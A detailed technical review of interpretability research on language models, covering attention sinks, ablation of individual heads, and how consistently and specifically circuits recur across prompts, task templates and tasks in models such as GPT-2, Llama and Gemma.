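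For some tasks, standard attention requires a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model should act only when a trigger token appears. Any single-layer model with standard attention that gets its error close to zero must put nearly all its attention on the beginning marker wherever there is no trigger. A model whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the same task without a sink.

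Sinks take up most of the attention in many models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement of almost 80% on the beginning marker in Llama 3 405B. Oskin found that 60% of attention in Mistral-7B went to sinks, defined broadly to include newlines and the first 64 tokens of each passage. But most heads usually still read from other tokens while sending much of their attention to a sink, so they are fully switched off much less often than these figures suggest. The median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of token positions, although a quarter of the heads did so at 22.6% or more.

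Whether a head is active or dormant depends on the input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* shows a head that has varied attention patterns on GitHub code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. This may be why a head can matter a great deal for code or addition but rank near the bottom on ordinary web text.

Attention to a punctuation mark is harder to interpret. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can act as a local sink but often collects information from the preceding tokens, so a head attending to it might be reading a summary of the sentence. In Llama 2-7B, the first full stop probably holds less of this information than most punctuation, since its stream takes in almost nothing in the middle layers, but it could still collect some in the first few layers.

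### Can a head be on every route and do nothing?

A head that is fully switched off does not appear on information flow routes, because its near-zero output gives it an importance below the threshold. A head with an activation frequency near 1 is therefore adding something substantial to the residual stream.

The head's output may still carry no information about the prompt. The beginning marker comes first, so it cannot attend to any other token, and its value vector for a given head is the same in every prompt. If that vector is not small and the head always gives it about the same weight, the head adds almost the same constant to the stream. The head could then be on every route without passing later layers any information about the names in an IOI sentence.

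Later layers may depend on a head's output even when it is the same across prompts, as Wang and colleagues suspected when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. Such a head could therefore seem essential when its output is replaced with zeros but irrelevant when it is replaced with its average.

Ablation results for sink heads are mixed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how removing single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B affects their scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Scores consistently changed little when the removed head attended heavily to the beginning marker. In deeper layers, the more a head attended to the marker, the less its removal tended to lower the score.

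Bair and colleagues found a different result for one head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It was among a few "universal heads" whose removal harms many different tasks, which they found in five of their six models, mostly in the first two layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing each head changed accuracy as follows, rounded to whole percentage points (L0H31 is head 31 in layer 0, the first layer):

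| Type of task | Without L0H31 | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −6 | −81 | −81 |
| Code | −47 | −63 | −41 |
| Swearing and rhyming | −7 | 0 | −8 |
| General benchmarks | −13 | −38 | −26 |

L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the beginning marker, yet zeroing it lowered the score on code by 47 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head may help set up the sinks that later heads use. The drop could also come from losing a constant part of the head's output, since they zeroed the output rather than replacing it with its mean. Either way, a head's attention weights are not enough to show that it is idle. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines inactive heads as those that can be zeroed out, and looks for them using several measures besides attention to the first token.

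The damage from removing a universal head is also weak evidence of its role in any one task. Without L1H29, the model often repeated a single sentence on maths problems, and it answered every question in one coding benchmark with the same prime-checking function. The head seems to support coherent output in general, so removing it makes maths scores collapse along with everything else.

### Seventeen components shared by six tasks

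Li and Subramani used EAP-IG, a contrastive method, to look for common components in Llama-3.2-3B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They cut each prompt's graph to the top 10%, then built a circuit for each task from the components that appeared in at least half of its graphs. All six circuits shared 17 components, 14 MLPs and three attention heads.

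That is half of the model's 28 MLPs but only three of its 672 heads. Still, three shared heads are far more than expected by chance. Each circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, and six random sets of that size would almost never share even one. The circuits contain between about 16 and all 28 of the MLPs, so six random selections of the same sizes would share about three.

To find out what the three heads do, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and measured where the heads attend from the last token:

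| Head | Beginning marker | Body of the prompt | Last token itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

L15H18 and L9H21 both attend to task-relevant words, though neither is specific to one task. L15H18 appears to perform the same general function on different words in each task. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. L9H21 splits its attention between the marker and the prompt, and attends more than most heads to the answer labels in the three multiple-choice tasks.

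L4H10 appears in all six circuits, which is surprising because it behaves as an attention sink. If it attended only to the beginning marker at every position, its output would be identical on the clean and corrupted prompts, and its EAP-IG score would be zero. It must therefore respond to the altered words somewhere. This might happen at the last token, where a quarter of its attention goes to other tokens, or at earlier positions, which count towards its score but not towards the attention figures. Ablating L4H10 alone would show how much the six tasks depend on that response.

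## How much of the graph recurs across examples of a task and across tasks?

The 17 components common to six tasks come from one model, and from circuits that already combine many prompts. Li and Subramani also measured recurrence directly from the per-prompt graphs, in five models and with two sizes of unit. By their criteria, a circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have different circuits. The two can conflict, because an MLP that appears in every graph for every task makes circuits look more consistent but less specific.

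### Recurrence within a task

The five models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For every example, Li and Subramani kept the top K per cent of components, using both EAP-IG and RelP. They then did the same for individual MLP neurons, the thousands of intermediate values that an MLP computes before combining them into one output. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, roughly 300 to 1,000 times their number of components.

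They define a task's circuit *S*<sub>P</sub> as the parts that appear in at least P per cent of its *n* per-prompt graphs. Reuse is the average share of a graph *C*<sub>i</sub> that lies inside this circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose every graph has ten parts. Four parts appear in every graph, five others each appear in 80% of the graphs, and rare parts fill the remaining places. On average, 4 + 5 × 0.8 = 8 of a graph's ten parts are common ones, so Reuse@50 is 80%. At P = 100%, only the four parts found in every graph count, and reuse falls to 40%. If each graph were a random 10% of the model, each part would appear in about 10% of the graphs, so none would reach the 50% threshold and Reuse@50 would be zero.

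With K at 10% and P at 50%, median component reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. Median neuron reuse was 3.9% and 4.5%, which is higher than random selection would give, but over 95% of the neurons in a typical graph were still outside the task's circuit. Stricter thresholds lower both component and neuron reuse. Under EAP-IG, mean component reuse was 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%, which counts only components that appeared in all 1,000 graphs. Neuron reuse was effectively zero by P = 85%.

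Some of the component reuse follows from the size of the graphs. In Gemma 2 2B, each graph has 24 components, and EAP-IG ranks the model's 26 MLPs so highly that they make up at least 20 of the 24 on average. Any two selections of 24 from 26 MLPs share at least 22, so reuse of 91% to 100% is nearly unavoidable in this model. Reuse is more informative in Llama-3.2-3B, where each graph has 70 components chosen from 28 MLPs and 672 heads. Every addition graph in that model contains all 28 MLPs, along with 42 heads that vary between graphs. Only 29 heads appear in at least half of the graphs, so at most 69% of the heads in an average addition graph can come from the task's circuit, compared with 100% of the MLPs.

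Li and Subramani also tested whether the recurring parts matter. They set the whole task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples, then did the same with a control set of randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLPs. They define the circuit's necessity as the accuracy without the control set minus the accuracy without the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 90% with nothing removed, 72% without the control set and 18% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. Average necessity for components was 0.56 under EAP-IG but only 0.11 under RelP, and for neurons it was about 0.5 under both.

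The EAP-IG figure for components is probably too high. The circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain 19 to 24 of its 26 MLPs, and the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28. That leaves too few MLPs for a matching control, so the control removes far fewer MLPs than ablating the circuit does. RelP's figure may be low because its component circuits lie mostly in later layers, so the control often removes early components, some of which are essential for any task.

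Reuse can also change during training. Li and Subramani measured it at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used EAP-IG, 500 examples per task and a threshold of P = 95%. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks.

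On addition and the multiple-choice tasks, the model's accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, so the consistent early graphs come from a model that could not do the task. They are weak evidence that the model starts with one general procedure and then learns to treat prompts differently. IOI is better evidence, because a larger IOI circuit, with K at 30%, was clearly necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, and reuse still fell during that period.

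### Recurrence across tasks

Li and Subramani measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 35 without each of the others, its specificity gap is 25 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does about as much harm, on average, as removing the task's own.

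| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, parts set to zero | Specificity gap, parts set to an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and the opposite is true of neuron circuits. The IOI neuron circuit is an exception, because removing it leaves IOI accuracy unchanged.

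The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, compared with an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG component circuits. The exceptions are the neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. These overlap by 0.35 to 0.56.

The figure of 0.56 partly reflects the attribution method. Even for the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlap by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. In the two Gemma models, MLPs make up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's component circuits, so the circuits for any two tasks are bound to be similar. RelP selects more heads in these models. Its component circuits for different tasks overlap by about 0.38 on average, and by almost nothing if a component has to appear in every graph. The two methods' scores are most similar in the Llama models (rank correlations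 of 0.39 to 0.61), but their circuits for the same task still overlap by only 0.15 to 0.45.

Graphs for different tasks could overlap heavily and still contain a few task-specific components. To look for these, Li and Subramani took the components that appear in every graph for a task and compared tasks in pairs. For each pair, they separately removed the components the tasks shared and those exclusive to each task. Removing the shared components hurt performance most on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself, which suggests that many of these components are noise or have no effect on their own.

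Addition lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. This is probably because addition depends on MLPs that the other tasks use less regularly. In Llama-3.2-3B, every addition graph contains all 28 MLPs, while graphs for the other tasks contain an average of 17 to 22.

### Does removing MLPs harm everything?

One objection is that the component experiment was bound to find no specificity. An MLP does many jobs at once, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that zeroing its output can also do harm simply by giving later layers an unnatural input.

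Li and Subramani checked this by repeating the experiment, replacing each component's output with its mean at the same token position over the target task's corrupted prompts instead of zero. The results hardly changed. For component circuits, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, and the gap for EAP-IG rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. Unnatural zeros are therefore not the main reason for the low specificity.

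The check does not rule out a floor effect. Replacing an MLP's output with an average removes its dependence on the prompt, and a model that has lost this dependence in 20 of its 26 MLPs can probably do very little. If removing any of the six circuits destroys performance on every task, the gap will be zero even if the circuits also contain task-specific parts.

RelP's results suggest that this happens to some extent. Its circuits contain 4 to 11 of the 26 MLPs in Gemma 2 2B, where the gap is 13.1 points, and 11 to 25 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the gap is 0.1 points. The circuits with fewer MLPs are the more specific ones, though the models also differ in other ways.

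The heads also overlap much less than the circuits as a whole. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition shares an average of 26 components with another task's circuit. About 18 of these must be MLPs, because the addition circuit contains every MLP in the model. That leaves about eight shared heads, out of 29 in the addition circuit and about 40 in the other, an overlap of roughly 0.12 for heads alone. Random sets of heads of those sizes would share about two, so some heads are still general-purpose, but most differ from task to task.

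The low gap still matters to anyone who wants to use these circuits to control a model, because removing a component circuit to disable one ability would disable others as well. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks task-specific components, and the maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that some models have them.

### Why small units look specific

Li and Subramani attribute part of the overlap to superposition, the tendency of neural networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. Two tasks may therefore share a head or an MLP while relying on different features inside it.

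Two prompts can share an MLP even if they use almost entirely different neurons in it. Each MLP in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. Suppose each prompt depends on a random one in a thousand of them, or about eight per MLP. Two prompts would almost always share the MLP, but the chance that they share even one neuron in it would be less than 1%.

Neurons could in principle be the wrong small unit, splitting up meaningful features that do recur. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite the residual stream as a combination of features. The feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits:

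| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% (range over tasks) | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference in reuse between neurons and features came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. A larger set of features did not increase reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

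A circuit that keeps only recurring parts can miss the mechanism. On IOI, 256 features appeared in at least half of the graphs, yet removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. The model could still be following the same procedure each time if names such as "Mary" and "Alice" activate different features.

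Low neuron reuse may also result partly from keeping too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the neurons with the highest average scores over 300 pairs of prompts, then tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, so a small fixed set worked across prompts on this task.

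Li and Subramani's graphs are far larger, with at least 22,900 neurons per prompt in the top 10% and about 2,300 in the top 1%. If only a few hundred neurons matter, most of each graph is neurons with tiny scores, and their ranking could easily change between prompts. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because agreement prompts are also simpler and more uniform than exam questions. But a reuse figure of 4% does not mean that only 4% of the important neurons recur.

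Connections between components are more task-specific than the components themselves. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the smallest number of top-scoring edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The median edge overlap between pairs of tasks was 0.11.

That overlap is still well above chance. The circuits for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and those for coloured objects contained 3.00%. Random sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.006, and the highest possible overlap is 0.24. Edge circuits therefore also have a common part, but they mostly differ between tasks, while component circuits are mostly the same.

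### Earlier evidence from related tasks

In several earlier studies, researchers found that related tasks share circuits and took this as a sign that the model reuses an algorithm. The best-known is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared IOI with a task where the model must name the colour of one of three coloured objects listed in the prompt. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

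In GPT-2 medium, researchers found 29 important heads for IOI and 28 for coloured objects. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The researchers patched only heads, so MLPs did not inflate this overlap.

Merullo and colleagues also looked at two less similar tasks. Of the 18 components in their greater-than circuit, only 3 were also in the IOI circuit and 4 in the coloured-objects circuit. Of the 16 components in their circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 were in both. These figures are shares of one circuit, so they are not directly comparable with the 78%, but they suggest that not all pairs of tasks have a high overlap.

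The researchers then tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way on both tasks. In the IOI circuit, inhibition heads steer the later mover heads away from the wrong name. On the coloured-objects task, these heads gave no useful signal, and the model chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The researchers then forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%.

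The higher accuracy alone is not surprising, since the researchers' intervention effectively identified the wrong answers for the model. The mover heads provide better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, even though the researchers had not altered them directly. This suggests that the connection between the two groups of heads works for colours as well as names.

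Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied three even more similar tasks: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, removing any one of four heads from the circuits lowered performance on all three tasks by more than 20%. Attention patterns suggested that one of these heads responds to neighbouring members of a series only if they are in order, and that another attends to the latest member and promotes its successor.

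Lan and colleagues found heads with similar functions in Llama 2-7B. Removing the heads in its sequence circuits also made 92% to 100% of answers to two-digit addition and subtraction problems wrong, compared with 20% to 33% for random sets of heads. They concluded that arithmetic shares circuits with sequence continuation. That may be right, but they ran this test only on maths-related prompts, so the heads may instead be needed for most tasks. Removing one of Bair and colleagues' universal heads, for example, ruins performance on nearly everything, including arithmetic. Testing the model on an unrelated task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

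In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, reversing and swapping the first and last symbol. They then learned a circuit of individual neuron activations for each operation. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, and the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42. Some circuits were large, which makes the lower values weaker evidence that the operations share components. One circuit kept 39% of all activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.24.

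### Shared algorithm or shared necessities?

Li and Subramani argue that these earlier studies did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This matters because, in their own results, even addition and science questions share many components. The criticism applies more to Lan and colleagues than to Merullo and colleagues, who compared unrelated tasks and tested how the heads interact.

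A more direct test is to run one task using only another task's circuit. Mondorf and colleagues did this and found that high overlap between two circuits does not guarantee that one can perform the other's task. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most, but they performed worse than most on other operations.

The test can also be misleading if two tasks often have the same answer. Swapping the first and last symbols leaves most symbols in place, so copying gives mostly correct output. The copying circuit scored 0.64 on the swapping task, where 1 means its output perfectly matched the full model's. On the symbols where the two tasks' correct outputs differ, it scored only 0.01.

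Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle grouped their tasks into formal ones, such as subject-verb agreement and forming plurals, and functional ones, such as IOI and naming capitals. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more in their edges with each other than with circuits for functional tasks, but they did clearly better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. A few shared edges may be enough for a circuit to work on another task if those edges are the important ones.

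Even when one circuit works on two tasks, the shared part may only handle the answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language. Both require a yes or no answer, so the paper doesn't establish whether the shared heads combine evidence or only produce the answer. The same problem affects Li and Subramani's three multiple-choice tasks, whose RelP component circuits overlap by 0.46 to 0.86. All three tasks require a letter as the answer, and all three corrupted prompts change the order of the options.

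Recurrence is better evidence of a shared mechanism when the algorithm predicts which heads the tasks should share. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the known mechanism requires previous-token heads and induction heads. Previous-token heads were strongly over-represented among the heads that recurred under all five conditions. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head recurred. Parts that every task requires might also have recurred, but they would not have matched the predicted mechanism so closely.

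Two tasks can also share an algorithm without sharing components. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for coloured objects in larger versions of GPT-2. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover heads on both tasks. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, so different tasks can rely on different ones.

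*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks. The most important heads and neurons overlapped little between tasks, but their roles were stable, with heads mainly combining and routing information while neurons stored it and carried out the instruction. This similarity is much looser than a shared algorithm, since many unrelated tasks could fit the same description.

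## Does rewording a prompt change the circuit?

Circuits for different tasks may differ because the tasks need different computations. Rewording a prompt is a stricter test because it changes the sentence but keeps the task the same. Three 2026 studies found that rewording changes the circuit, but each compared something different: the signals that heads receive, the edges in per-prompt graphs, or how well a circuit found on one version of a task works on another.

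### Prompt families in IOI

An IOI prompt can introduce its two names in either order. In the standard example, the names appear as "Mary", "John", "John", and the answer is "Mary". This order is called ABBA, where A is the correct answer and B is the repeated name. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. Franco and colleagues combined both orders with 15 wordings, such as sentences that start with "While" or "Then", and made 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in total. They then used ACC++ to trace one graph for every prompt the model answered correctly.

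The researchers compared the graphs in pairs with the Jaccard index. Two graphs shared an edge only if the same component sent a signal to the same head through the same channel of its query-key matrix. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar graphs into groups. The prompts in each group form a prompt family.

The families differed between models. GPT-2 small had one family for ABBA and one for BABA, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M had many smaller families, which followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated the prompts cleanly. The families were more distinct when Franco and colleagues compared signals than when they compared only heads or only edges, so much of the variation is in the signals the heads receive rather than in which heads take part.

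To see what separates the two families in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the signals arriving at each head in the most typical graph from each family. Many were similar. The main exception was L9H9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output. Its incoming signals in the two graphs arrived at the same token but had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in broadly opposite directions.

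In the BABA graph, the correct name is the second of the pair. Four heads mark it with a signal that an automated procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 then attends to the marked name. In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so this signal cannot pick it out. L9H9 instead relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

The labels are the least certain part of this account. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. The difference between the signals does not depend on the labels.

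Swapping two names in a prompt also changed its graph more than translating the prompt did. Franco and colleagues ran IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on a multilingual model called mGPT, and the graphs grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar graphs, though with four languages there are only six pairs to compare.

Franco and colleagues have softened their main claim. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, they wrote that there is no single circuit for IOI in the models they studied. In the ICML 2026 version, they replaced this with the claim that the circuits form "well-defined clusters" whose heads receive systematically different signals. The new wording fits the evidence better, since two families can differ in their signals while using largely the same heads.

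The graphs come only from correct answers, so the families show how the models succeed at IOI and leave out any circuits behind wrong answers. This probably makes little difference for GPT-2 small, which answered 98.8% of ABBA prompts and 99.6% of BABA prompts correctly when Rai and colleagues tested it on a similar set. The effect could be larger in a model that fails more often on some wordings than on others, because the hardest wordings would contribute fewer graphs, all from their easiest prompts.

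### Two groups of agreement circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much sharper split in subject-verb agreement. They wanted to explain why paraphrased prompts had produced very different circuits in earlier work, and used a variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step.

Researchers scored the edges of GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts. The prompts came from 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. For every prompt, they kept the same number of top-scoring edges, enough for the circuits' behaviour to differ from the full model's by less than 20% on average. The patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

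Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways. But their thirty templates for agreement produced only two groups of circuits, so the number of distinct circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of phrasings.

Part of the split may also come from which word changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. In six of the 15 patterns, the altered noun is the last word of the prompt, so the information about whether it is singular or plural is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the altered noun comes earlier, so attention has to carry that information forward. A contrastive method would find different edges in the two cases even if the model chose the verb the same way once the information had arrived.

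Their clearest example of a failed transfer involves two circuits, one from each kind of prompt. The first prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the altered words are near the start, and the second is "The teachers the parent", where the altered word is the last one. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13, about ten times the chance level.

On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verbs 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, and the prompt's own circuit preserved a difference of 0.07. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong verbs. The second prompt's circuit did work on the first prompt, where it preserved a difference of 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows that a circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's behaviour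 on another.

Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depend on the prompt template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Their evidence for IOI in GPT-2 small is weaker, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, did not reach their 20% target.

### Do sparse models use one circuit for every template?

One possible remedy is to train models in which most weights are zero. These weight-sparse models have smaller task circuits, perhaps because they have to handle every template with the same parts. Wu and colleagues tested this on sparse models trained on code, using two tasks: closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python.

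The results show no sign that the sparse models merge their circuits for different templates. The best comparison is between a dense model and a sparse one with a similar test loss. The sparse model has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million parameters. When circuits contained about 5% of all edges, the average overlap between templates on the quotation task was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the "else" task, it was 0.39 in both.

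Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. On the "else" task, it went from 0.36 with 14.8 million nonzero weights to 0.45 with 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation task. A model with fewer nonzero weights may have to use each one for more purposes, so higher overlap between templates is not evidence that it has learned one procedure for the whole task.

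These overlaps are still more than ten times the chance level of about 0.03. The circuits in the coding tasks differ partly between templates, whereas the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common.

### Does a circuit for one version work on another?

Overlap does not show whether a difference between two circuits matters for the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues tested this directly by finding a circuit on one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. They built 32 versions of four tasks:

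- **IOI (7 versions)**: These vary the name order, the number of people and whether the sentence is active or passive. One adds a filler sentence, and another replaces the names with labels such as "Person X".
- **Entity binding (17)**: The prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one of the boxes. The versions vary the number of boxes, the position of the relevant one, the punctuation and the type of box label.
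- **Arithmetic (5)**: These are sums with two or three numbers, such as "10 + 50 =", and three ways of asking for a sum in words.
- **Sequence completion (3)**: A list of names repeats, and the model has to continue it. The versions vary how much of the list it has to match to find the right continuation.

For each version, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model did badly. They compared only versions that differed in a single respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

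A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the target version's own circuit by more than a margin for sampling error. This margin was set by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much a circuit's score varied, and its median was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
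| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and nearly all of those vary the number of boxes or the position of the relevant one. Only 14 pairs test rewording in the ordinary sense, changing just the phrasing, word order or punctuation. Nine of these are for IOI, three for arithmetic and two for entity binding. All 14 transferred in at least one direction. Of the nine IOI pairs, two transferred both ways and seven only one way.

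The seven pairs that failed both ways involve larger changes. Three replace names with letters in IOI, one pair for each of the three models. One compares prompts about three people with prompts containing a filler sentence, and the other three vary the position of the relevant box.

Some of these seven failures are also marginal. For one of the position pairs, the borrowed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and the version's own circuit had 1.08. Rai and colleagues counted this as a failed transfer because the borrowed circuit scored lower, although it was closer to the full model's score of 1. The results for letters are more convincing. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, while the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, while the names' own circuit scored 0.73.

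### What one-way transfer can mean

Of the 136 pairs, 86 transferred in only one direction, so the overall result depends heavily on how one interprets this outcome. Rai and colleagues suggest two explanations. The mechanism for one version may include everything the other needs, as a procedure for adding three numbers might also add two. Or the versions may have different mechanisms that overlap enough for one circuit to work on both.

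A third possibility is that one of the circuits is simply poor. Each circuit has the same share of edges, and on some versions that is not enough to recover much of the model's behaviour. Such a circuit can look as if it fails to transfer when it does about as badly on its own prompts. Name order in GPT-2 small is a good example, because Rai and colleagues found those circuits both with EAP-IG and by ablating each edge directly:

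| Method | Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| EAP-IG | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Direct ablation | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Direct ablation | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With EAP-IG, the ABBA circuit scores only 0.07 lower on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. It fails the transfer test because the BABA circuit does much better on BABA prompts, so the failure mostly reflects a weak ABBA circuit. With direct ablation, the ABBA circuit works well on ABBA prompts but scores 0.33 lower on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit works equally well on both. This is better evidence of a real asymmetry, in which BABA prompts need something that ABBA prompts do not.

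This would fit Franco and colleagues' account of the two families. If the BABA circuit contains the general parts that ABBA prompts use, plus the heads that mark the second name, it should work for both orders. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would explain how GPT-2 small can have two prompt families and also a single set of edges that works for both. A transfer test cannot detect a change in the signal along an edge, because an edge that stays in the circuit carries whatever the model sends along it.

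One-way transfer can also reflect a very small difference. In arithmetic, the margins were only 1.3 to 3.1 points and no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 3 points, so the two pairs that count as one-way are close to transferring both ways.

### A modest difference in edges

Rai and colleagues also compared the circuits' edges. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. They take the lower overlap in the first group as further evidence of separate mechanisms.

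The difference is small next to the range that one could expect. Two circuits from separate halves of the same version's prompts overlap by 0.58, so a pair of versions with identical mechanisms would probably not score much higher. Two random sets of edges would overlap by 0.026. For circuits of equal size, these figures correspond to the following shares of common edges:

| Pair of circuits | Jaccard index | Share of each circuit in common |
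|---|---|---|
| Same version, different prompts | 0.58 | 73% |
| Versions that transfer both ways | 0.54 | 70% |
| Versions that transfer neither way | 0.45 | 62% |
| Random edges | 0.026 | 5% |

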